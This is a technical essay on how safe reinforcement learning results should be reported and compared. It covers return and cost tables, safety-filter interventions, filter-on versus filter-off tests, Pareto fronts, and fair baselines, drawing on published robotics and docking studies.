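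In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues observe that performance fluctuates most in the navigation tasks, where the layouts are highly random, so a mean without a spread is hardest to interpret there. For example, on the car task where FOCOPS had a cost of 31.66 in OmniSafe, they report a normalised cost of 0.93, or about 23. The two libraries implement the algorithm separately, which may explain why it passed in one and failed in the other, but a single bad episode could also explain it.

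## Reporting reward and cost together

Even with enough seeds and episodes, a policy's average cost is hard to interpret without its return. A robot that never moves usually has zero cost, while one that ignores every hazard may have a high return. Researchers report the two numbers in several ways, most of which can hide residual violations.

### Learning curves and tables

Many papers plot return and cost in separate charts, both against training steps. Hazra and colleagues present most of their results this way, with a dashed line at the cost limit. A reader can see whether the average cost ended below the line, but can't tell which returns go with which costs. Suppose the return curve ends at 15 and the cost curve at 20, each averaged over four seeds. All four policies may have a return of 15 and a cost of 20. But two could have a return of 28 and a cost of 40, while the other two have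 a return of 2 and a cost of 0, so that no policy is both useful and safe.

Separate curves can also lead readers to combine the highest return from one stage of training with the lowest cost from another, although no single policy had both.

Tables of final results often highlight the best return among the policies that meet the cost limit, as Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium paper does in green. Under this rule, a small difference in cost can decide the winner. The OmniSafe paper, also by Ji and colleagues, gives results for two Lagrangian methods on a task where a car drives to goals. TRPO-Lag has a return of 27.04 and a cost of 26.80, and RCPO has a return of 18.71 and a cost of 23.10. With a limit of 25, only RCPO passes, although TRPO-Lag's return is 45% higher and the costs differ by less than their standard deviations.

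The rule can also select a useless policy. When a simple robot had to press buttons in Safety-Gymnasium, only one of the eight constrained methods met the limit, and its return was 0.00 times PPO's. When a racing car had to press them, none of the eight did.

The same paper compares software libraries by dividing average normalised return by average normalised cost over ten tasks. The Lagrangian version of PPO scores 0.64 in the researchers' own library and 0.41 in an older one, but the higher-scoring implementation exceeds the cost limit on three tasks and the older one on only two. The ratio also grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, so a policy that earns almost no reward can get a very high score.

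### Safety penalties in the return

Another way to get a single number is to subtract a multiple of the cost, $R-\lambda C$. The ranking then depends on the weight $\lambda$. For example, a policy with a return of 18 and a cost of 25 ranks above one with a return of 9 and a cost of 1 only if $\lambda$ is below 0.375.

The same problem is harder to notice when the environment's reward includes safety penalties and the researcher leaves them in during the test. A fall in return may then come from more violations, worse performance on the task, or both. The return can also stay the same if better task performance offsets the penalties for more violations.

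This happened in the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues. They calculated every test return with all the safety penalties included, even for agents that had trained without them. One group of PPO agents trained on 2D docking with a formula-based projection filter and no penalty. Their published returns can be split roughly into two parts, assuming that the average episode started 125 metres from the target and ended 20 metres from it:

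| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Points for approaching and docking, less failures (estimate) | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| Safety penalties (estimate) | −21.07 | −19.27 |
| Published return | −18.84 | −18.49 |

Removing the filter cut the success rate by three quarters, yet the return rose slightly. Crashing instead of docking loses only 2 points, no more than the penalty for 20 steps of speeding. The unfiltered episodes were also less than half as long, which left less time to accumulate speeding penalties.

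Another group of agents trained with the formula-based switching filter and no penalty. Removing the filter lowered their success rate from 0.85 to 0.83 and raised their return from −22.5 to −18.3. They counted as independent of the filter under Hamilton and colleagues' test for dependence, yet without it they violated a constraint at 155 of 230 steps.

The remedy is to log the task reward and the safety penalties separately and leave the penalties out of the test return. Agents can still train with the penalties.

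Success rates can merge safety and performance in the same way. If a collision counts as a failure, a 70% success rate could mean that the robot collided in 30% of episodes or ran out of time in 30%. The docking success rate reflects crashes but not speeding on the way to the dock.

Reporting success and safety separately helps, but doesn't show how often they occur together. If a robot reaches its goal in 80% of episodes and avoids violations in 80%, it could do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of episodes. A table removes this uncertainty if it gives separate counts for success with a violation, success without one, failure with a violation, and failure without one.

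### Five numbers for each policy

Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021), built a filter that finds safe actions by querying a simulator, so it doesn't need the robot's equations of motion. They combined it with a PPO policy in Safety Gym and reported that both the average episode cost and the cost rate were zero in all their experiments.

If the filter prevents every violation, the measured cost is zero whether it corrects the policy twice in an episode or 700 times. Reports of cost measured with the filter on should therefore include the number of interventions and the episode length, which together give the intervention rate.

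A minimum record for one policy has five numbers: the return and cost with the filter, the return and cost without it, and the interventions per episode with the filter on. Here is an invented example, in which two policies drive a car to goals in episodes of 1,000 steps:

| Invented results | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter | 20 | 20 |
| Cost with the filter | 0 | 0 |
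| Interventions per episode | 12 | 310 |
| Return without the filter | 19 | 24 |
| Cost without the filter | 6 | 180 |

A paper that reported only the first two rows would show a tie. The interventions suggest that B relies heavily on its filter, but a cautious filter might have corrected many harmless actions. The filter-off cost shows that B is unsafe without the filter. B's return rises without the filter because the car can take shortcuts through hazards, so comparing returns alone would favour B. The filter-off return is needed too, because a policy that stopped moving without its filter could have a cost of zero.

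Hamilton and colleagues' results include a similar pair. Both groups of agents used PPO on 2D docking, and the researchers tested both with the simulation-based switching filter. One group trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations, and the other trained with the filter and no penalty:

| Published results | Trained with a violation penalty | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|
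| Return with the filter | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Success rate with the filter | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Interventions per episode | 0.6 | 137 |
| Return without the filter | 2.1 | −22.4 |
| Violations per episode without the filter | 1.0 | 148 |

The groups are almost indistinguishable by return and success rate with the filter on, but very different without it.

The published tables leave out one of the five numbers, the violations with the filter on, because a single column holds interventions when the filter is on and violations when it is off. That number would show directly whether some of the docking filters let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit, as the returns suggest.

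### Comparing policies at equal cost

The record describes one policy. Comparing two training methods is harder, because one may produce a lower cost and the other a higher return. The solution is to train policies with each method at several levels of caution and compare their returns at the same filter-off cost.

For a Lagrangian method, the researcher can vary the cost limit. This has no effect on a policy trained behind a perfect filter, because its training cost is always zero. For such a policy, the researcher can vary the penalty for corrections instead. These invented results come from tests without a filter:

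| Invented results | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-trained, low penalty | 60 | 21 |
| Filter-trained, medium penalty | 20 | 17 |
| Filter-trained, high penalty | 5 | 13 |
| Lagrangian, limit of 50 | 48 | 22 |
| Lagrangian, limit of 25 | 24 | 18 |
| Lagrangian, limit of 10 | 9 | 12 |

Drawing straight lines between neighbouring policies gives the return at any cost in between. At a cost of 10, the return is about 14.3 for the filter-trained policies and 12.4 for the Lagrangian ones. At a cost of 40, it is 19.0 for the filter-trained policies and 20.7 for the Lagrangian ones. Training with the filter is therefore better when very few violations are acceptable and worse when many are, which a comparison of one policy from each method couldn't have shown.

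A robot can achieve the average return and cost at any point on the straight line between two policies by choosing one of them at random before each episode. For example, using the high-penalty policy in two thirds of episodes and the medium-penalty policy in the rest gives a cost of 10 and a return of 14.3.

### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

A scatter plot with cost on one axis and return on the other shows all these policies at once. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the invented results, four of the six policies are on the front. The high-penalty policy dominates the Lagrangian policy with a limit of 10, because it has a lower cost and a higher return, and the Lagrangian policy with a limit of 50 dominates the low-penalty policy.

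A plot that shows only the front can make a method look better just because its designers trained more policies. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the return at a given cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2. If the returns are normally distributed, the best of 5 policies will on average be about 2.3 points above the mean and the best of 20 about 3.7 points, so the method with 20 seeds will seem better. Plotting every seed, with the front drawn over them, avoids this and shows how many policies performed much worse than those on the front.

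Hypervolume reduces a front to one number. It is the area of the region that the policies dominate, bounded by a reference point with cost $c_{\text{ref}}$ and return $R_{\text{ref}}$. If the $n$ policies on a method's front have costs $c_1<\dots<c_n$ and returns $R_1<\dots<R_n$, all better than the reference point, then

$$HV=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_{i+1}-c_i)(R_i-R_{\text{ref}}),\qquad c_{n+1}=c_{\text{ref}} .$$

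A larger area is better, but the choice of reference point can reverse the ranking. With a reference return of zero, the invented policies give:

| Reference cost | Filter-trained | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 280 | 198 |
| 100 | 1,715 | 1,756 |

If the reference cost is 25, the two policies with costs of 60 and 48 add nothing to the hypervolume. If it is 100, most of the hypervolume comes from policies whose costs few designers would accept. A sensible reference cost is the highest cost the application can tolerate, chosen before the test. Even then, the plot is more informative than the hypervolume, which can be the same for a front that is good at low costs and one that is good at high costs.

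### Standing still and ignoring safety

Two simple policies make any of these formats easier to interpret. The first does nothing, and the second maximises reward without regard for cost.

In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks, the robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so a robot that stands still has a return of zero. Its cost is also zero if it starts outside the hazards. On the OmniSafe task with the car, PPOSaute has a return of −0.65 and a cost of 22.90. It meets the cost limit of 25, but standing still would be better on both measures. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper's goal task with a robot dog, two constrained methods had a normalised return and cost of 0.00, as a motionless robot would. Another method earned 30% of PPO's return at half the cost limit, so meeting the limit did not require standing still.

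Researchers should still test the do-nothing policy instead of assuming its cost is zero, because some tasks have moving obstacles that can hit a stationary robot. For a drone, doing nothing has to mean hovering, since cutting the motors would cause a crash.

Comparing agents with a do-nothing policy can also reveal a contaminated return. A spacecraft that never fired its thrusters would score between about −1 and −2.3, depending on where it started, according to the docking task's published rewards and equations of motion. Agents that docked in 83% of episodes but were speeding most of the time scored far worse, at −18.3. One group of soft actor-critic agents docked in only 0.5% of episodes without a filter but scored −1.5, which is within the do-nothing range and far better than the score of the agents that usually docked.

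The reward-only policy shows how much return is available and how dangerous it is to pursue it. Together, the two policies define a useful scale:

$$\tilde R=\frac{R-R_{\text{still}}}{R_{\text{reward}}-R_{\text{still}}},$$

where $R_{\text{still}}$ is the return of the do-nothing policy and $R_{\text{reward}}$ that of the reward-only policy. A value of 0 means no better than standing still, and 1 means as good as the reward-only policy. Simply dividing by the reward-only return, as Ji and colleagues do with PPO, gives the same result only if standing still earns nothing. Suppose a walking robot gets 1,000 points for staying upright and PPO earns 2,500. A policy with a return of 1,250 scores 0.5 by simple division but only 0.17 on this scale.

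The scale also depends on how well the reward-only policy learned its task. On a task in the Safety-Gymnasium paper where a simple robot pushes a box, RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return while meeting the cost limit. PPO had evidently learned the task badly, so its return was a poor guide to the return that was possible.

### What published results reveal about residual violations

The tables in the Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe papers contain two of the five numbers, return and cost without a filter, mostly for policies that were also trained without one. These numbers can help a researcher judge whether a filter-trained policy's residual violations are unusually high, but the tables don't include residual violations.

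Readers of the Safety-Gymnasium paper can multiply the normalised cost by 25 to get the average cost, but they can't recover the original return because the table gives PPO's return only as 1.00. Averages over several tasks leave out even more information. Ji and colleagues report that Lagrangian PPO reduced cost by 98% on the speed-limited robots while losing 45% of the reward. Both figures match their table, but the swimming robot still exceeded its cost limit by 11%.

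The OmniSafe paper gives returns and costs in their original units, with standard deviations, so a reader can place the policies on a scatter plot. The standard deviations don't show whether the policies with high returns also had high costs. A footnote confirms that the early-terminated methods' costs of exactly 25.00 come from their stopping rule. Another table compares OmniSafe with two other libraries on the speed-limited robots, but it gives only returns, with no measure of speed. In that table, PPO earned 4,296 points on the four-legged robot. In the later table, after longer training, it earned 5,978 points on the same task with a cost of 958.

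In their 2025 paper, Hazra and colleagues plot returns and costs as curves and summarise the violations in a chart that combines several tasks. These plots show which methods met the limit on average, but they don't pair each policy's return with its cost. For the multi-car driving simulations, the text compares the methods only by total reward. The researchers say that the cars maximise this reward by avoiding crashes and staying on the road. A method whose cars crash less but drive more slowly could therefore earn the same total as one whose cars crash more but drive faster.

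The drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, also published in 2025, comes closer to the full record because they tested filter-trained policies with the filter both on and off. However, they show the violations with the filter off only in a chart.

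## Choosing a fair unfiltered baseline

If a policy trained with a safety filter reaches its goal in 92.7% of tests with the filter off, it may have learned a great deal from the filter or almost nothing. To tell which, researchers need to compare it with a policy trained on the same task without the filter. They can train this baseline in several ways, and the right one depends on what they want to claim.

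### Five baselines and the questions they answer

| Baseline | Filter in the baseline's test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward training | Off | Is the filter-trained policy safer than one that had little reason to be safe? |
| Training with a violation penalty | Off | Did the policy learn more from the filter than it would from a simple penalty? |
| Constrained training with a Lagrange multiplier | Off | Does training with a filter beat the standard way of meeting a cost limit? |
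| The filter-trained policy itself | On | How much does the policy depend on its filter? |
| A plain policy that gets the filter only for the test | On | Does training with the filter improve the combined system? |

Plain training rewards only the task. If a filter-trained policy is much safer than a plain one, it has evidently learned something about safety, but perhaps not from the filter, because filter-trained policies often also lose reward for each correction, and some begin their training episodes in safer states. Plain training is the right baseline if the filter was the only change, because the comparison then shows whether the corrections alone made the policy safer or more reckless.

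Penalty training subtracts an amount from the reward at each violation. It is the obvious alternative to a filter because it takes one line of code, but the amount is hard to choose. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, calls the method extremely sensitive, since a large penalty can make an agent too cautious to do its task and a small one may have no effect. A baseline with a badly chosen penalty can be as weak as plain training, so it makes sense to try several sizes.

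Constrained training removes the need to guess. It starts from a limit $d$ on the average cost and looks for a policy $\pi$ and a number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, that solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Bigl[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's average return and cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary penalty training, with $\lambda$ as the price of one unit of cost. At the solution, the price is roughly the return that one more unit of permitted cost would buy. If raising the limit from 10 to 11 would add 0.3 to the best return, $\lambda$ settles near 0.3.

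A Lagrangian method lowers its penalty weight only while violations are below the limit, so with a limit of zero the weight can never fall. Every violation during training raises it permanently, and it may grow until standing still scores best. Researchers comparing an unfiltered baseline with a filter that allows no violations should therefore try a few small positive limits as well as zero.

Comparing a filter-trained policy's unfiltered result with its own filter-on result measures only how much the policy depends on the filter. Adding the filter at test time to a plain policy, one trained without it, evaluates the policy and filter as a whole system. In the drone experiment with model predictive safety certification, plain policies averaged a return of 200.2 with the filter on, and the best filter-trained policies averaged 214.1. Both groups were tested with the filter, so the 13.9-point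 gap comes from differences in training.

### A lead of 41 points or less than one

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter, because such robots have noisy sensors and little computing power to spare. They first tested their method on a simple navigation task, in which a simulated robot crosses a walled square to a goal without hitting round obstacles. The start, goal and obstacles change between episodes, and the robot always starts somewhere safe.

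The filter uses a control barrier function $h$, the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. It limits the robot's speed towards that object to $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. If a proposed action would exceed this limit, the filter removes the excess speed and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

The researchers also added a shaping term to the reward. One part of it depends on the difference between the proposed velocity $v$ and the filtered velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$:

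$$100\left(e^{-\|v-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/0.5^2}-1\right).$$

One part of the reward is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −100 for large corrections. The other part, as printed, rewards the robot for satisfying the barrier condition by a margin, so it provides a signal even far from any obstacle.

Yang and colleagues trained four variants with PPO, using the filter, the shaping term, both or neither. They then tested them in 1,000 random environments. They also repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the robot's velocity. These are the success rates:

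| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter on, with disturbances | Filter off, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 51.4% | – | 55.0% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 96.7% | 36.8% |
| Shaping only | – | 91.9% | – | 87.6% |
| Filter and shaping | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.7% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the shaping term beats the plain policy by 41.3 points. It beats the policy trained with shaping alone by only 0.8 points, so nearly all of the 41.3-point lead comes from the shaping term. With 1,000 tests for each policy, the standard error of the 0.8-point difference is about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 3.1.

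Without shaping, training with the filter seems to have made the policy worse. Tested without the filter, its success rate was 12.7 percentage points lower than that of the plain policy, which never had a filter. This gap is far larger than sampling error can explain. The policy's success rate was also 60.1 points lower than its own filter-on result, which shows that it depends on the filter. That comparison alone would not show that it did worse than the plain policy.

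The results under disturbances are the best evidence for combining the two methods. The policy trained with both leads the one trained with shaping alone by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.8, but that interval covers only the choice of test environments. Yang and colleagues don't say how many training seeds they used. If they trained one policy per variant, and success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a lead of 4.1 could easily arise by chance.

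The plain policy was also a weak baseline. Its reward subtracted only 1 point for a collision, while a single step at full speed towards the goal earned 20. The penalty for running out of time was 10 points, so a robot stuck behind an obstacle lost less by hitting it than by waiting. The shaping term could be much larger than either penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the robot proposes to drive at 1 metre a second towards an obstacle 0.2 metres away, the filter would reduce its speed by 0.8 metres a second, and the shaping term would subtract about 92 points for that one step. A plain reward with a collision penalty of 50 or 100 would have been a useful fifth variant, because it would show how much of the gain needs a barrier function.

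The policy trained with shaping alone is a stronger baseline than it may appear. Its reward contains $v_{\text{safe}}$, so the software had to calculate the filter's correction at every training step, even though it never applied it. Comparing this policy with the one trained with both shaping and the filter therefore isolates the effect of applying the corrections. That effect is close to zero in the final success rates without disturbances. However, Yang and colleagues report that the filtered variants converged faster and avoided violations during training, which matters if a robot has to learn outside a simulator.

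The experiments on a real humanoid can't separate these causes. The policy trained with both methods climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, and a policy trained without either stumbled. But the successful policy was also trained with a modified reward for lifting its feet and a penalty for the force on the swinging foot. The experiments didn't include a stair-climbing policy trained with these reward terms and no filter.

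### Penalty training in the docking study

Hamilton and colleagues reached a similar result with other tasks and filters. They concluded that training with a violation penalty and no filter most consistently gave the best policies in tests without the filter. If training has to be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. That combination often did better than the violation penalty alone with PPO, but not with soft actor-critic (SAC).

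These are their PPO agents for two-dimensional spacecraft docking, tested without the filter. The filter-trained ones used the switching filter with a formula for the safe set:

| Training | Success | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.47 | 132.1 |
| Violation penalty | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Filter | 0.83 | 154.9 |
| Filter and penalty | 0.89 | 1.2 |

Agents trained with both the filter and the penalty look about a hundred times safer than agents trained with neither, but they are no safer than agents trained with only the penalty. The safety came from the penalty. The filter may have helped agents learn to dock, since those trained with both docked more often than those trained with only the penalty. With ten seeds this is uncertain, because a few agents that never docked could account for much of the difference.

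SAC agents trained with the penalty alone averaged 17.9 violations per episode when tested without the filter, compared with 59.3 for agents trained with both the penalty and the filter. However, neither group learned to dock, so this is little evidence about useful policies.

### What has to match

Hamilton and colleagues found three unfair practices in published comparisons. Researchers had given the safe agents easier starts, made the ordinary agents learn to recover from crashes, and tuned the learning settings of their own method while leaving the ordinary method at its defaults.

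A fair comparison between a filter-trained policy and an unfiltered one has to match six things:

- the reward terms, including any penalty for corrections
- the starting states, in training as well as in the test
- the rule that ends an episode
- the effort spent on tuning
- the number of environment steps
- the safety knowledge built into the filter

Some of a filtered policy's training conditions are easy to reproduce for an unfiltered one. The unfiltered policy's reward can include a penalty for corrections if the filter runs in shadow mode during training, computing corrections without applying them. Its episodes can also start only from states that the filter certifies, which takes one check per episode.

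Tuning is harder to match because identical settings don't make the comparison fair. Hamilton and colleagues used the same established settings for every group trained with a given algorithm. This is transparent, but the docking rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, which the researchers suggest partly explains why SAC struggled. Sauer compared constrained algorithms with shields and found that the learning settings could greatly affect the balance between performance and safety, and that which kind of method was safer depended on the task. The fairest approach is to give each method the same number of tuning runs and choose its settings by the same rule, measured with the filter off. Choosing by the filter-on return would handicap the filter-trained policy. In the drone experiment, the penalty that gave the best return with the filter on led to a collapse without it.

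Oh and colleagues compared methods under uneven conditions in an otherwise careful study. For one of their filters in Safety-Gymnasium, they tried several values of the safety threshold and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, but they ran the rival method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), exactly as released. They say that all methods had the same model capacity, but according to their appendix the CPO policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, while the others had two of 256 and so roughly ten times as many weights. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) is more careful on this point. It uses the same network architecture and training schedule for its baselines as for its own method, and it tries extra settings for the two constrained baselines.

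A comparison based on environment steps depends on which steps are counted toward the filter. Oh and colleagues compare methods after 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. But their filters rely on a backup policy that had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the shorter training run. The filter that looks ahead also simulates up to 100 further steps for each action it checks, or up to 10 million over the shorter run. Because one filter can serve any number of tasks in the same environment, the 2 million steps can fairly be divided among them. With 20 tasks, each one's share would be 100,000 steps. With a single task, a CPO policy trained for 2.1 million steps would be a better match.

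Safety knowledge is the least visible difference between a filter-trained policy and a plain one. A filter may contain equations of motion, a formula for braking distance or a map of dangerous states, all of which a plain policy has to learn by crashing. If the filter-trained policy turns out safer, the gain may come mostly from that knowledge rather than from filtering. Giving the baseline the same knowledge in another form addresses this problem.

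*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce communication. The safety filter predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if that state would violate a limit. The unfiltered baseline uses the same prediction as the cost in a Lagrangian method, so a predicted violation lowers the reward but the policy's action still goes ahead.

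On three small systems, the baseline's intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than the filtered policies', and its violation rate reached 35% on one of them. On a three-dimensional quadrotor, where the researchers used SAC instead of a simpler algorithm, the baseline had no violations and slightly longer intervals than the filtered policy (0.311 seconds against 0.302). With SAC and the same knowledge, the filter gave no measurable advantage there. All of these tests compared a system that kept its filter with a policy that had none.

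### Equal steps or equal violations

Matching the number of training steps lets the unfiltered policy commit far more violations while it learns. The unfiltered drone policies broke a constraint in 82.8% of their training steps, and the filter-trained ones in about 0.22%. Allowing both the same number of violations, which one could argue is the fair budget, would leave the unfiltered policy too little training to learn to fly. It would get about 2,700 steps, or 11 flights, for every million steps of filtered training.

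Which budget is fairer depends on what a violation costs during training. Let $\rho$ be the share of training steps in violation, and let $k$ be the cost of one violation relative to the cost of one ordinary step. A budget of $B$ then pays for

$$N=\frac{B}{1+k\rho}$$

steps. For the drone, this gives:

| Cost of a violation, in steps | Filtered steps for each plain step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
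| 1,000 | 259 |

In a simulator, a crash only requires a reset, so $k$ is close to zero and it is fair to give both policies the same number of training steps. Most filter-off studies train in simulation, where an equal-violation budget would only serve to make the baseline lose. On a real drone, a crash may require a day of repairs, so allowing both policies the same number of violations comes closer to what the user cares about. Even then, the baseline should be allowed to train in simulation first if the filter was designed or trained there.

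An equal-violation budget also has to include violations from building the filter. Oh and colleagues report zero violations for one of their filters, but they count only violations during the task policy's training. The filter's backup policy was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it presumably failed many times in its 2 million steps.

Researchers can use the same runs to report results by training steps and by training violations. They can save the policy at intervals, test each copy with the filter off, and plot the filter-off cost against each budget. Readers can then use the plot that suits their application.

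### The case for keeping the filter

Testing a policy without its safety filter assumes that the policy will have to operate without it. Many researchers reject that assumption. They consider the filter part of the system, like the brakes of a car, so they think the policy should be judged with the filter in place.

Oh and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final version in July 2026, give the clearest theoretical reason in their proof that a perfect filter takes nothing away from the best safe policy. Write $V(s')$ for the value of the next state $s'$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$. The best an agent can do behind the filter $\phi$ is

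$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\bigr\}
=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\bigr\}.$$

The two sides are equal because a perfect filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Both problems therefore have the same solution, so a designer can rely on the filter for safety and train the policy only for the task.

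In their experiments, a simulated car either drove to a fixed goal among four pillars or drove quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The baselines were CPO and a SAC policy whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the goal task, the filtered policies matched the return of the SAC baseline, while CPO needed much longer training to do so. On the circle task, the policy with the look-ahead filter learned faster than the rest and finished with the highest return. The researchers think this is because driving fast near the wall is both rewarding and dangerous, so the filter prevented a lot of wasted exploration.

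These baselines suit the claim that filtering needn't reduce performance. They can't show what the policies learned about safety, because Oh and colleagues didn't test the filtered policies without their filter. The SAC baseline learned some safety by itself, since its violations became rarer during training. It would quite possibly be safer than the filtered policies if all of them drove unfiltered.

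If the filter is going to stay, the most informative baseline is a policy that gets it only for the test. *Turning Safety into Competence* includes four of these. Its robot dogs play a touchdown game, in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained policies with four standard methods, then tested them without the filter and with it. In one version of the game both robots try to score, and in the other one attacks and one defends. All figures are percentages, and the arrows run from filter off to filter on:

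| Training | Wins, both score | Safe episodes, both score | Wins, attack and defence | Safe episodes, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Violation penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
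| With the filter | 76.5 (filter on) | 90.0 (filter on) | 77.5 (filter on) | 87.9 (filter on) |

When both robots try to score, the violation-penalty policy with the filter is almost as safe as the filter-trained one, but its win rate is 23 points lower. The filter supplies the safety in both cases, so the difference in wins comes from training. According to the researchers, the baselines had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions that it had to override.

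The researchers write that adding the filter changed the baselines' win rates by at most 7.4 points, but this holds only when both robots try to score. In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter lowered the early-termination policies' win rate by 22 points without making them safer. Using only filtered baselines in that game would have made three of the four methods look weaker than they were.

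The table also shows that real filters can be far from perfect. Even the policy trained with this filter had a violation in 10% to 12% of episodes with the filter on. The theorem doesn't cover such an imperfect filter. The researchers didn't test their own policy with the filter off, so it is unknown how much the policy itself contributed to the safe episodes.

### Removing a filter from training or from the test

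Papers often report results with the filter "removed", which can mean two different experiments. The researchers may have tested a finished policy without the filter, or trained a new policy that never had one.

Haroon and colleagues say that removing their filter shortened the average interval between control updates by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. They almost certainly compared policies trained and tested with the filter to new policies trained and tested without it, rather than removing the filter from policies already trained with it. They disabled both the filter and the penalty for triggering it, report the best checkpoints from three seeds, and explain the result by the filter's effect on training, all of which suggests that they trained new policies.

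A comparison of that kind adds two effects together. Let $J_{\text{on,off}}$ be the result of training with the filter and testing without it, and so on for the other combinations. Then

$$J_{\text{on,on}}-J_{\text{off,off}}=\underbrace{(J_{\text{on,on}}-J_{\text{on,off}})}_{\text{dependence}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{on,off}}-J_{\text{off,off}})}_{\text{effect of training}} .$$

For the navigation policies that Yang and colleagues trained with the filter and no shaping, the left side is $98.8-51.4=47.4$ points. The right side is the sum of 60.1 points of dependence and −12.7 points from training. The system did well because the filter was on in the test, although training with it had made the policy worse. Reporting only the 47.4 points would make the filter look like a great success and hide the harm to the policy.

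The two experiments can also differ in the other direction. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, Haroon and colleagues report that the filter intervened in 0% of steps with the trained SAC policy. If that figure is exact, switching the filter off would have changed nothing in those flights, and the policy showed no dependence on it. Yet policies trained without the filter and its penalty tilted the quadrotor about twice as much, so the filter, the penalty or both affected what the policy learned.
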